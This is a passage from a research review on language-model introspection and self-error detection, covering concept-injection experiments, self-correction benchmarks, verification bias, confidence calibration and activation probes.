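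Singh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the moral labels before training the probe. The new groups still reflected something in the activations, but no longer anything in the meaning of the text. The model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. For groups made by another method, a simple classifier given only each token's initial values, before any layer had processed them, matched or beat the model.

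They found the same in an experiment where the prompt contradicted what the model knew, for example by saying that Rome is the capital of France. The task was to predict how strongly the model held the correct belief, on a three-level scale. Llama-3-70B was right about itself 46 percent of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48 percent. A classifier that saw only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50 percent for Llama and 57 percent for Gemma. Much of the answer is therefore available without any access to the model's state. The comparison does not show that the classifier is better, because it could learn from up to 450 examples while the models had 30.

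The original experiments cannot show that the models did anything other than read the text, even if shuffled labels are too strict a test of introspection. A person, for example, may know that they are anxious without being able to report an arbitrary combination of signals in their brain.

Lindsey's experiment does rule out the possibility that the model detects the injection by reading the text, since the text doesn't change when the injection starts. But Singh and colleagues object that "someone has altered my activations" and "something is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials, so the experiment can't show which of the two the model detected. They added trials that had no injection but whose prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false alarms, but they also reported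 injections on these new trials. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to irregularity could explain the reports. They do not conclude that models cannot introspect, and they concede that a genuine monitor might recognise a state without knowing its cause. A general sense of irregularity would be useful for catching errors if errors set it off. Goel and colleagues' probes detected planted errors but hardly predicted wrong final answers, which gives little reason to expect that errors would set it off.

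### Does an injection merely make the model less certain?

*Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post on experiments with 14 open models, offers a simpler explanation. A model normally gives "no" a much higher score than "yes" when asked about injected thoughts. If an injection disrupts the model's processing and shrinks the gap between the two scores, the model will sometimes say yes without having detected anything. The injection continues while the model writes the rest of its answer, which makes the concept's name more likely, so the model names it correctly. The post calls this effect concept leakage.

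Lindsey's control questions could have missed such an effect. Suppose that an injection raises the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 3 points. If "yes" starts 10 points behind, its probability rises from 0.005 percent to 0.09 percent, and the model still almost always answers no. If it starts 2 points behind, its probability rises from 12 percent to 73 percent. An obvious question like "Is the Earth flat?" could therefore get no extra yes answers even if the injection shifted the scores just as much.

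On average across the models, an injection shifted answers to the question about injected thoughts about as far towards "yes" as it shifted answers to unrelated factual questions. The mean difference in scores was 0.01, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.16. The difference varied widely between models, from 4.1 for one small Qwen model to −2.8 for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

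Another test injected one concept and asked about a different one, for example "masquerades" when the question was about "oceans". None of the 14 models was significantly more likely to say "yes" when asked about the injected concept. A further test reversed the questions, so that "yes" was the obvious answer to the factual ones. Injections moved several models towards "no", as the explanation predicts, but other models behaved erratically. The pattern was clearer across individual questions, where injections tended to shrink large gaps between "yes" and "no" in either direction.

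Some evidence does not fit this explanation well. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues stopped the injection before asking about it, so it could not directly push the model to name the concept during its answer, yet the model could still recognize most of the nine concepts. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. Lindsey's prefilling test is also hard to explain by uncertainty alone, because an unrelated concept did not have the same effect as the matching one. Other results fit the explanation better. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that injections moved answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. In several conditions, these answers moved more than answers about introspection did.

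None of the 14 models came from Anthropic. In the discussion of *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, one participant liked the explanation but objected that it could not be applied to Anthropic's post-training until someone ran the mismatch test on Claude, which only Anthropic can do. The same post cites an argument in favour of Lindsey's method, concept injection. According to this argument, when a change to a model produces an accurate self-report, most tests cannot rule out that the change affected the report without going through the state the report describes, and concept injection does the most to rule this out.

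There is also reason to doubt that training would produce introspection at all. The forum post *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* argues that models learn to predict text that other systems wrote, so knowledge of their own states seems to bring no advantage. A reader replied that models see many examples of people introspecting. The reader granted that learning to imitate these examples is training in acting, but suggested that real introspection might be the easiest way to imitate them if a model's processing were similar enough to human thought. The argument changes somewhat in post-training, when the model learns from its own outputs and a developer can reward it for admitting that it doesn't know something.

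In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models, tested several explanations that do not involve introspection, and examined how far models' habit of denying that they have mental states affects their answers. He calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks that other factors explain much of what looks like introspection in open models. Outsiders cannot test the models that are the most plausible candidates for introspection, so he argues that researchers with access to them must now show that they differ from open models. His conclusion fits most of the evidence on open models, but no one has yet tested an alternative explanation for Claude's success rate of 20 percent with no false alarms.

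### Predictions for each kind of failure

Even if models have some privileged access to their own internal states, it should help them only a little in identifying ordinary errors. Opus 4.1 missed most injections even at the best setting Lindsey found, although the prompt described what to look for. Ashuach and colleagues found only a small advantage in natural conditions, and they used trained probes, which may detect information that a model can't report.

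The predictions below compare a model with an outsider of equal ability that sees the same text. The model has "some access" if its activations inform its answer about itself, and "no access" if it has only the text and its general knowledge.

| Failure | Some access | No access |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of reasoning and arithmetic | The writer catches slightly more errors at the same false-alarm rate, mainly in steps where it was unsure. It does no better on steps it got wrong confidently. | The outsider catches as many, and more if the writer is biased towards its own work. |
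| Errors of fact | The writer recognizes some of its guesses, but not false beliefs that it holds firmly. | The writer has no advantage over an outsider that knows the same facts. |
| Judging which answers are likely to be wrong | This is where the advantage should be largest. The model's confidence predicts its own errors better than the outsider's does, especially on questions that only one of them gets right. | An outsider that has seen the model's past results predicts its errors equally well. |
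| Spelling, counting and length | The model may sense that it is unsure of a spelling or a count, but it still cannot see the letters inside a token. | Success depends on what the model has learned about spelling and whether it counts step by step. |
| Formatting | The writer has no advantage. Both models can find a missing bracket in the text, and neither can see a table overflow on the page. | The result is the same. |
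| Token use and cost | The model forecasts short answers better than the outsider does, but not long tasks whose course depends on files and tools. | An outsider with the same task description and past usage figures forecasts at least as well. |
| Repeatability | The model can identify answers that were nearly a tie between two options. It cannot know what other runs produced. | Both models judge from the question, and expect more variation when it is vague or hard. |
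| Habits, abilities and reasons | Self-reports change when the model's behaviour changes, even if nothing in the text mentions the change. | Self-reports follow the wording of the question and common beliefs about AI, and resemble what the model says about other models. |

If the writer has privileged access, replacing it with another reviewer should also make the review worse, because the new reviewer lacks evidence that the writer had. Without privileged access, switching to an equally capable model loses nothing and may help, because the new reviewer's mistakes may be different from the writer's.

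Both columns predict blind spots for cost and determinism. They predict blind spots for formatting only when the fault is invisible in the text, and for tokenization only to the extent that a model hasn't learned to spell out its words. Both also predict a blind spot with no technical cause, for false beliefs that a model holds firmly. So neither column predicts that blind spots will cluster around tokenization, formatting, cost and determinism.

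## Errors of reasoning, arithmetic and fact

A competent reader can usually find a mistake in a sum or a proof from the text alone. If blind spots depend mainly on where the evidence is, models should do better here than with bills or page layouts. Early tests were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023, published at ICLR 2024), Huang, Chen and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. GPT-4's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 after one review and 89.0 after two. GPT-3.5's score on commonsense questions fell from 75.8 percent to 38.1.

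Huang and colleagues found that some studies reporting gains from self-correction had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. The model therefore revised only wrong answers, so revision couldn't lower its score, and on a multiple-choice test even random guessing would raise it. Without the key, GPT-3.5 changed right maths answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. The survey by Kamoi and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found that self-correction worked with reliable external feedback or after large-scale further training. Developers have since put a great deal of training into reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

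### What newer models have changed

By 2026 the early result had partly reversed. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on five newer models, and a second pass raised the combined score on every benchmark. The gains were largest on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems, in which the model must assign true or false to each variable to make a logical formula true. Such assignments are hard to find but easy to check by substitution.

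Stav and colleagues report how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong on a second pass. Dividing these counts by the number of answers that were initially wrong and initially right, respectively, gives rates that differ between SAT and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

| Model | SAT: wrong answers repaired | SAT: right answers spoiled | Exam: wrong answers repaired | Exam: right answers spoiled |
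|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 0.5% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini Pro (3 on SAT, 2.5 on the exam) | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

On SAT, the models corrected most of their wrong answers and kept nearly all the right ones, so they could evidently tell them apart. On the exam, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek abandoned most of their right answers. Their scores still rose because they started with few right answers to lose and many wrong ones to correct. DeepSeek's rise from 13.5 to 20.0 percent looks more like the result of guessing again than of checking successfully.

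A second pass also requires extra calls to the model, and Stav and colleagues did not test other uses for those calls. In the earlier study, a vote over nine answers scored 88.2 percent on GSM8K, while a debate between copies of the model, also using nine answers, scored 83.0 percent.

Reasoning models do much of their checking in the reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 traces from each of eight such models on maths problems. They compared the first answer in each trace with the answers reached in later passages. More than 90 percent of the later passages ended with the same answer, and for most models fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. These passages used 17 to 48 percent of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points to the score.

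Many first answers were right and needed no correction, so the 2 percent doesn't measure how often models fix their wrong answers. Kang and colleagues also did not count errors that a model fixed before reaching its first answer. But once a reasoning model has given an answer, further checking seems to correct it only rarely. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found only five failed answers that DeepSeek-R1 corrected by checking afterwards, and all five corrections concerned formatting.

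Traces full of checking are still useful for training. Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on traces cut off after either the first answer or the sixth, keeping the total number of tokens equal. The longer traces raised the final score by 4.05 points on average, and 3.75 of those came from better first answers. Reasoning training may therefore reduce errors mainly by helping models avoid them or catch them early. The errors that remain may be harder to fix. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), Yin Li found that weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger models, whose errors were deeper.

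### The same error in two places

Scores before and after a review can't show whether a model left an error alone because it lacked the knowledge to fix it. Self-Correction Bench, in which Tsui placed the same error in the user's message or in the model's own reply, can show this. As a formula, Tsui's measure of the gap is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

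If a model's accuracy is 90 percent after the user's errors and 32 percent after its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.32/0.90, or about 64 percent. The average for the 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5 percent.

The benchmark has three datasets. SCLI5 pairs trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with wrong answers. For GSM8K-SC, GPT-4.1 inserted errors into solutions to school maths problems. PRM800K-SC contains maths solutions with genuine errors made by a language model. The table gives the average accuracy of the models without reasoning training.

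| Dataset | Items | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 286 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui found the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4, which fixed 99.7 percent of the trivial errors when they came from the user but 42.7 percent when they were its own. Four open models also had an average blind spot of 62.8 percent on puzzles about logic and object tracking, so the problem extends beyond maths.

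Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can be large even when the two correction rates are close. Llama-3.1-8B fixed 18.1 percent of the user's errors in PRM800K-SC and 2.0 percent of its own, a difference of 16 percentage points and a blind spot of 0.89. On GSM8K-SC, the difference was 63 points and the blind spot was 0.97.

The benchmark also never asks the model to check anything, so after "The answer is 3." the model may just end its turn.

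### Why models pass over their own errors

To test whether the blind spot comes from the lack of corrections in ordinary post-training data, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that contained corrections, and the blind spot shrank by 76.0 percent. More than 98 percent of the traces had nothing to do with maths, so the model probably learned a general habit of going back to correct mistakes rather than better arithmetic. The 76.0 percent figure slightly overstates the improvement in self-correction. On GSM8K-SC, the share of its own errors that the model fixed rose from 1.9 to 36.3 percent, but the share of the user's errors that it fixed fell from 65.2 to 55.6 percent, which also narrowed the gap between the two.

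Reasoning models, whose training includes many such corrections, had little or no blind spot. Appending "Wait" cut the average blind spot of the other models by 89.3 percent. It raised DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy from 56.7 percent to 90.2 percent, close to the 90.8 percent of DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart.

Tsui also looked for the cause in the activations of two small models. Tsui took the activations at the end of an error in the model's reply, subtracted those at the end of the same error in the user's message, and averaged the differences to get a direction that tracks who is speaking. Subtracting three times this direction from Llama-3.1-8B's activations as it processed errors in its own turn raised its accuracy on GSM8K-SC from 1.9 percent to 25.8, still far below the 65.2 percent it reached on the user's errors. A random direction of the same length had no effect. "Wait"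 barely moves the activations along this direction, so it must work in some other way. The direction may also reflect more than the speaker, because the model starts a new reply after a user's error but is in the middle of one after its own.

Even when asked to review its reasoning, a model can be less likely to reject an error that appears only there than one that is repeated elsewhere. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false intermediate result in a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit that reasoning. In some runs they also repeated the false result in a user's message, a tool's output or a block labelled as memory. On problems where it had not corrected the error unprompted, Qwen2.5-72B explicitly rejected the false result 16.7 percent of the time when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, and 70.0 percent when the memory block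 repeated it. Repeating it inside the model's reasoning helped little. Warning the model that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3.3 percent.

The models often worked out the right final answer without mentioning the false step, so a person reading such an audit would not learn that the reasoning contained an error. Changing the role made no significant difference to the final answers, but with 30 problems per test, Chen and colleagues could have missed a sizeable one. A separate test omitted the audit and used maths problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly. The model adopted a false claim about 83 percent of the time when it was planted in the model's own reasoning, and at most 3.3 percent of the time when the same claim came from another source. DeepSeek-R1 named the false result in every trial, wherever it appeared.

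### A mathematical theory of the blind spot

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) proposes a theory of why the blind spot arises. For each token, a matrix, J, describes how a small disturbance in the activations there changes the activations at the next token. The product of these matrices over the whole text is another matrix, F. The eigenvalues of F are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks a disturbance in certain directions, and its spectral radius, ρ, is the largest of their absolute values. If ρ is below 1, disturbances die out when F acts on them repeatedly, and if it is above 1, some of them grow.

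Petrova and Vejsiu treat a model's own error as a disturbance of this kind. They argue that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the error then grows until the model finds it at least as convincing as the truth. They also argue that a word such as "Wait" restores self-correction if κ, the word's relative effect on the activations, is greater than (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

The theory rests on two doubtful assumptions. It assumes that the activations at each token equal those at the previous token plus an adjustment, but language models build up their activations this way from layer to layer, not from token to token. The proof also treats the user's error as fixed text and the model's error as a disturbance in its activations. In Tsui's experiment both errors are fixed text and only the markers around them differ, so the theory assumes the difference it is meant to explain.

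The condition for "Wait" also has problems. The theory predicts a blind spot when ρ is 1 or more, but the threshold for κ is then zero or negative, so almost any word should work. To reproduce Tsui's 89.3 percent, Petrova and Vejsiu set ρ to 0.95, where their theory predicts no blind spot. Their proof also derives that κ must be below the threshold but concludes that it must be above it.

Some reported measurements fit the theory. Two text models with ordinary post-training had ρ values of 1.31 and 1.22 and blind spots above 60 percent, while two reasoning models had ρ values of 0.81 and 0.74 and blind spots below 10 percent. But the two pairs also differ in their training, which is Tsui's explanation for the blind spots, so the measurements cannot establish that ρ is the cause.

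### Errors that models make themselves

Tsui's headline figure of 64.5 percent comes from errors that the tested model did not make. To test natural errors, Tsui showed three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters their own wrong answers as if the user had written them. Tsui also used two of these models in the main tests, so their results are comparable.

| Error, shown as the user's | Llama-3.1-8B fixed | Qwen2.5-7B fixed |
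|---|---|---|
| Planted in a trivial answer | 79.7% | 68.2% |
| Planted in a school maths solution | 65.2% | 89.5% |
| Made by a language model in a maths solution | 18.1% | 57.6% |
| Made by the tested model itself in maths | 9.9% | 6.4% |

The models fixed between 4.3 and 10.8 percent of the natural errors, including factual ones from a second source. Qwen2.5-7B fixed 5.3 percent of the factual errors, no better than it did on mathematical ones, while Llama-3.1-8B fixed 10.8 percent.

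The natural errors come from harder problems, which explains some of the fall. But when Tsui left out two sets of olympiad-level problems, the figures in the last row rose only to about 12 percent. Selection probably explains much of the rest, because many of the other models' errors are on problems that Qwen can solve, while all of Qwen's own errors are on problems it has just failed to solve.

For these small models, unused knowledge accounts for at least 4 to 11 percent of errors. Tsui rightly calls this a lower bound, because the test counts only correct final answers and gives no credit to a model that notices an error but can't fix it. Even if the true share were three times as high, most of the errors would have some other cause. Wu and colleagues' results also suggest this, since their models learned to recognize planted errors but still missed most natural ones on Sudoku.

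When a model has the knowledge to correct an error but doesn't use it, simple measures can help, such as starting a new conversation or adding the word "Wait". If it lacks the knowledge, it needs outside help, such as a source, a calculator or a reader who knows more. Tsui did not repeat the test on larger models or on reasoning models. These models know more, but they also make fewer of the easy errors, so the share of their errors they could fix might be higher or lower.

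In longer projects, new evidence may expose an earlier mistake. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traced corrections made by teams of people and AI agents during X-ray experiments. The same participant made, caught and fixed the error in only 7 to 13 percent of the corrections. Some of the agents that revisited their own statements may have done so because of later events. The figures cover only corrected errors, so they do not show how many went unnoticed.

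### When checking repeats the mistake

When a model checks its answer in a new conversation, the answer no longer appears in the model's own turn, but the model may still misjudge the problem in the same way. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images, then judge in a new conversation whether their own answers were correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0 percent of their wrong answers.

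To test whether the models were simply lenient, Jin and colleagues had each one judge wrong answers from all six without saying which model had written them. They adjusted for how readily each model approves answers and how believable each model's errors are. Every model was still more likely to accept its own errors, with odds ratios between 2.32 and 8.53. A model that accepts half of the comparable errors made by others would accept 70 to 90 percent of its own.

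The model that wrote an answer caught fewer of the answer's errors than the other models did, but it should have caught more if privileged access helped here. This comparison used only wrong answers, so it does not show whether the models also favoured their own right answers. Medical images are also a hard case. Five of the models tested accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones.

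Jin and colleagues then asked the models to solve the problems again without seeing their first answers. When the first answer was known to be wrong, the new attempt repeated the error or gave a compatible one 79.0 percent of the time, so the models were not merely deferring to an answer they could see. The models also did not always rely on the image. When the researchers replaced it with a similar one, the models still accepted 66.4 percent of the wrong answers they had accepted before and 70.4 percent of the right ones.

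Repeating the review helped little. After five rounds of revising its answers based on its own verdicts, a model had corrected only 1.5 to 5.9 percent of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset. Between 67 and 96 percent were still wrong, but the model judged them correct.

Agreement between a model's answer and its review is weak evidence that the answer is right. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured such agreement in ten frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 491 concepts such as Bayes' rule. Each model was asked to write something with a particular property and then to judge whether its text had that property. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement averaged 0.89 when the model had written a valid example of a concept. When it had deliberately given an incomplete explanation for a right answer, agreement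 was −0.08, no better than chance.

Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared agreement with how often the models repeated clinical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. Models with higher agreement repeated more of them, even after allowing for their scores on a medical exam (p = 0.036). This result is tentative because it covers only ten models, and within a single model, agreement on a concept did not predict mistakes about it (p = 0.66). A general tendency to say yes would also raise agreement, and Mancoridis and Hitzig could not fully separate the two. Still, a team that chooses a model for its high agreement with itself may get one that approves its own mistakes.

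Jin and colleagues had more success when they asked the model a narrower question than whether its answer was right. In their method, MirageCheck, the model solves the problem again without seeing its first answer, then turns the difference between the two answers into a specific question about the image, such as which side a feature is on. It answers that question in a new conversation without seeing either answer, and uses what it observes to decide whether the first answer stands. This lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the first answer. An earlier version ran the check only when the two attempts disagreed, so it could not catch an error that a model made both times. It reversed the models' acceptance of 23.9 percent of the wrong answers they had accepted and 12.1 percent of the right ones.

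## Whether a model knows which answers are likely to be wrong

A reviewer that labels answers only "right" or "wrong" doesn't show how certain it is. If a model instead gives each answer a probability of being right, a developer can accept the answers that are probably right and send the doubtful ones to a person. Estimating these probabilities is also the task at which privileged access should help a model most.

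### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches the model's success rate, so that 80 percent of the answers given 80 percent confidence are right. Confidence discriminates if wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones. A model that answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and gives every answer 80 percent confidence is calibrated, but its confidence does not distinguish the 200 wrong answers from the right ones.

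| | Confidence in the 800 right answers | Confidence in the 200 wrong answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 99% | 90% | 0.188 | 1.0 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same confidence, so its confidence can't be used to pick out errors. Model B is far too confident when it is wrong, but its wrong answers all have confidence below 95 percent, so a developer can catch every error by rejecting answers below that threshold.

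To calculate calibration error, a tester groups the answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For Model B, this is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.188. AUROC, which measures discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

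Calibration is much easier to repair. A developer with some graded answers can rescale the confidence without changing the model. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports on 554 placements that GPT-4.1 made in a collaborative task. The model's token probabilities implied 97 percent confidence on average, but only 53 percent of the placements were right. Rescaling lowered the average confidence to 53 percent and barely changed the AUROC, which went from 0.64 to 0.62.

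### Asking and sampling

The cheapest way to estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong is to ask the model for a probability. Another way is to ask it the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. This repeated sampling needs no access to the model's activations, but the developer pays for every extra answer.

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) compared these methods on 16 models, with 30 samples per question. Wu, Jiang and Aragam also tested their own method, C3, which puts an irrelevant sentence, such as one about tourists visiting a castle, before the question and measures how much the answers change. The table gives the average AUROC.

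| Benchmark | Asking | Sampling | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (SVAMP) | 0.532 | 0.861 | 0.917 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.542 | 0.643 | 0.722 |
| School statistics (MMLU) | 0.496 | 0.577 | 0.597 |
| Short factual answers (SimpleQA) | 0.490 | 0.792 | 0.823 |
| Long factual answers (FActScore) | 0.496 | 0.858 | 0.873 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 0.528 | 0.812 | 0.847 |

Asking the model for its confidence was hardly better than chance at identifying wrong answers. Yet on CommonsenseQA it had a lower calibration error than sampling (0.191 against 0.224), so a tester who looked only at calibration would have chosen the worse method for finding errors.

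Some newer models do slightly better than these averages. In *When Words Fall Short* (2026), the stated confidence of GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3 Flash had an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.69 on maths. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) finds Claude Fable 5 close to calibrated when the evidence is easy to find, while GPT-5.6-sol states about 98 percent confidence and is right about 82 percent of the time. When the evidence was buried, most of GPT-5.6-sol's errors came with high confidence. About 22 of the 118 answers it gave a confidence of 90 or more were wrong, as were four of the five it gave a confidence between 60 and 89.

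A later release date does not guarantee better estimates of whether an answer is correct. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 and GPT-5 scored 0.117. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, though newer than GPT-5, scored 0.367, which is worse than the 0.25 that would result from assigning 50 percent to every answer.

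Working through a problem first often improves a model's estimate of whether its answer is right, but it can also make the model more certain without making it more accurate. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its chances on logic problems before and after attempting them. Its calibration error rose from 0.341 to 0.472, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that stated confidence is a weak guide to correctness because it reflects a model's commitment to its answer more than whether the answer is right. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later they saw their answers again and decided whether to give each one to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average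 of 0.16 AUROC.

That gap alone is weak evidence, because a model that simply withheld its low-confidence answers would also produce one. For the four models that do not write out reasoning, Kumaran removed the part of the stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. High stated confidence therefore mainly indicates that the model will stand by its answer. Token probabilities predicted correctness better than stated confidence did in these four models, but not in reasoning models, perhaps because the uncertainty there is spread over a long trace rather than concentrated in the final answer.

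### When wrong answers agree

Sampling several answers to the same question can reveal likely errors if a model gives different answers when it doesn't know the right one. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested whether reasoning models still do this. It used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without written reasoning, so each model's weights were the same in both conditions.

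Each model answered every problem eight times. If n of the answers are wrong, and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, the chance that two random wrong answers coincide is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

C is the share of pairs of wrong answers that match. If four of six wrong answers are identical and the other two are unique, C is 12/30, or 0.4. Reasoning raised the average C in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of maths problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on hard science questions. The increase also appeared in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could restrict to problems the model got wrong both with and without reasoning. Without this restriction, the averages cover different sets of problems, because a model gets fewer wrong when it reasons.

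When a model gives a wrong answer with reasoning on, its other attempts are more likely to give the same answer, but this doesn't make voting over several answers worse overall. With reasoning on, the models were right in fewer than half of their attempts on 14 percent of problems, compared with 37 percent without it, so the vote could go wrong on fewer problems.

In the extreme case, the model makes the same mistake every time. Althoubi cites an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which a sampling method detected errors with an AUROC of 0.88 when the samples varied, but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, when all fifteen gave the same wrong answer. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) covers only answers to which the model gave at least 95 percent probability. On these, sampling scored 0.52 to 0.54, while the entropy of the last layer's output, which measures how widely the remaining probability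 is spread over other tokens, scored 0.69 to 0.73. The entropy therefore held some information about the errors that would not have shown up in the model's answers, however many times someone asked.

### Reading the activations

A trained probe can use traces of this kind. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) built Gnosis, a small network that takes as input a model's activations across the whole answer and its attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. They had each model answer about 14,000 maths problems and 40,000 trivia questions, marked the answers against a key, and trained Gnosis to predict the mark without changing the models themselves.

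On new questions, Gnosis had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.97 for maths and 0.83 to 0.89 for trivia, depending on the model. On MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions outside its training, it scored 0.74 to 0.83. It usually beat Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as an outside judge, but for the maths answers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, Gemini scored 0.92 and Gnosis 0.85.

The evidence of whether an answer is correct is spread over the whole answer. On maths, a simpler probe that read only the final answer token of a small Qwen model scored 0.86, while Gnosis scored 0.95. Gnosis also came close to its full accuracy after seeing 40 percent of an answer, so a developer could use it to stop a failing attempt early. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports that probes on a model's activations before it starts to write predict success on maths and coding much better than surface features such as question length.

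Gnosis is a separate network, and its output never enters the model's text. As with Goel and colleagues' probes, the model may not be able to put into words a signal that Gnosis can detect.

A model can also act on an internal signal that is only weakly related to whether its answer is right. Kumaran trained two probes on the activations of Gemma 4 31B just after it had answered a question. One predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer, with an AUROC of about 0.94. The other predicted whether the answer was right and reached only 0.66, about the same as the model's stated confidence and token probabilities combined. On these short multiple-choice questions, the second probe found little information about Gemma's errors beyond what those two measures already provided.

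Gnosis's success is also only weak evidence of privileged access. When Ghasemabadi and Niu trained it on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and used it to judge the maths answers of a related 4-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.93, compared with 0.96 for a version trained on the larger model. Much of what it detects is therefore shared by related models, which fits Ashuach and colleagues' finding that a model's own activations gave no advantage on maths.

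### What models learn when they train to predict their accuracy

If models don't report their chances well by default, a developer can train them to. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, did this with ten open-weight models, using multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model predicted its accuracy before answering, and the test topics were different from the training topics. When the untrained models stated their chances in words, the correlation with their accuracy was 0.04. After training, with a probe supplying the prediction, it was 0.73. (The comparison changes the format as well as the training, so training may not deserve all the credit.)

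Yax and colleagues then asked what the models had learned to predict. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gives the right option, and its output consistency as

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them. If a model gives one of four options 97 percent and the others 1 percent each, its consistency is 0.88. If the favoured option is right, its accuracy is 0.97, and if it is wrong, its accuracy is 0.01. Consistency is the same in both cases.

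On medical topics outside the training set, one Qwen model's predictions correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It predicted success on many questions that it reliably got wrong, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25 percent, the level of pure guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was lower than that. On arithmetic, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84), but the test problems, which multiplied numbers of up to five digits by a single digit, were very close to those in the training data. When Yax and colleagues gave the arithmetic-trained models questions on science and medicine, the models' predictions also followed consistency.

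So the models had learned to tell how concentrated their answers were, and this ability carried over to any subject. They had also learned how well they usually do on particular kinds of question, much as an outsider could from their results, but this helped only on questions close to the training data. The models were small and answered without written reasoning, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

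For a developer, the worrying errors are those that a model makes confidently and every time. A model that has learned a false statement as firmly as a true one gives both the same concentrated probabilities. On unfamiliar questions, its trained confidence will be high for both, and repeated sampling will return the same wrong answer. The model's privileged access to how settled its answer is therefore helps identify wrong guesses, but hardly helps with false statements it has learned firmly. The weak traces in the last layer can help detect these errors, but with an AUROC of about 0.7, they miss many of them.

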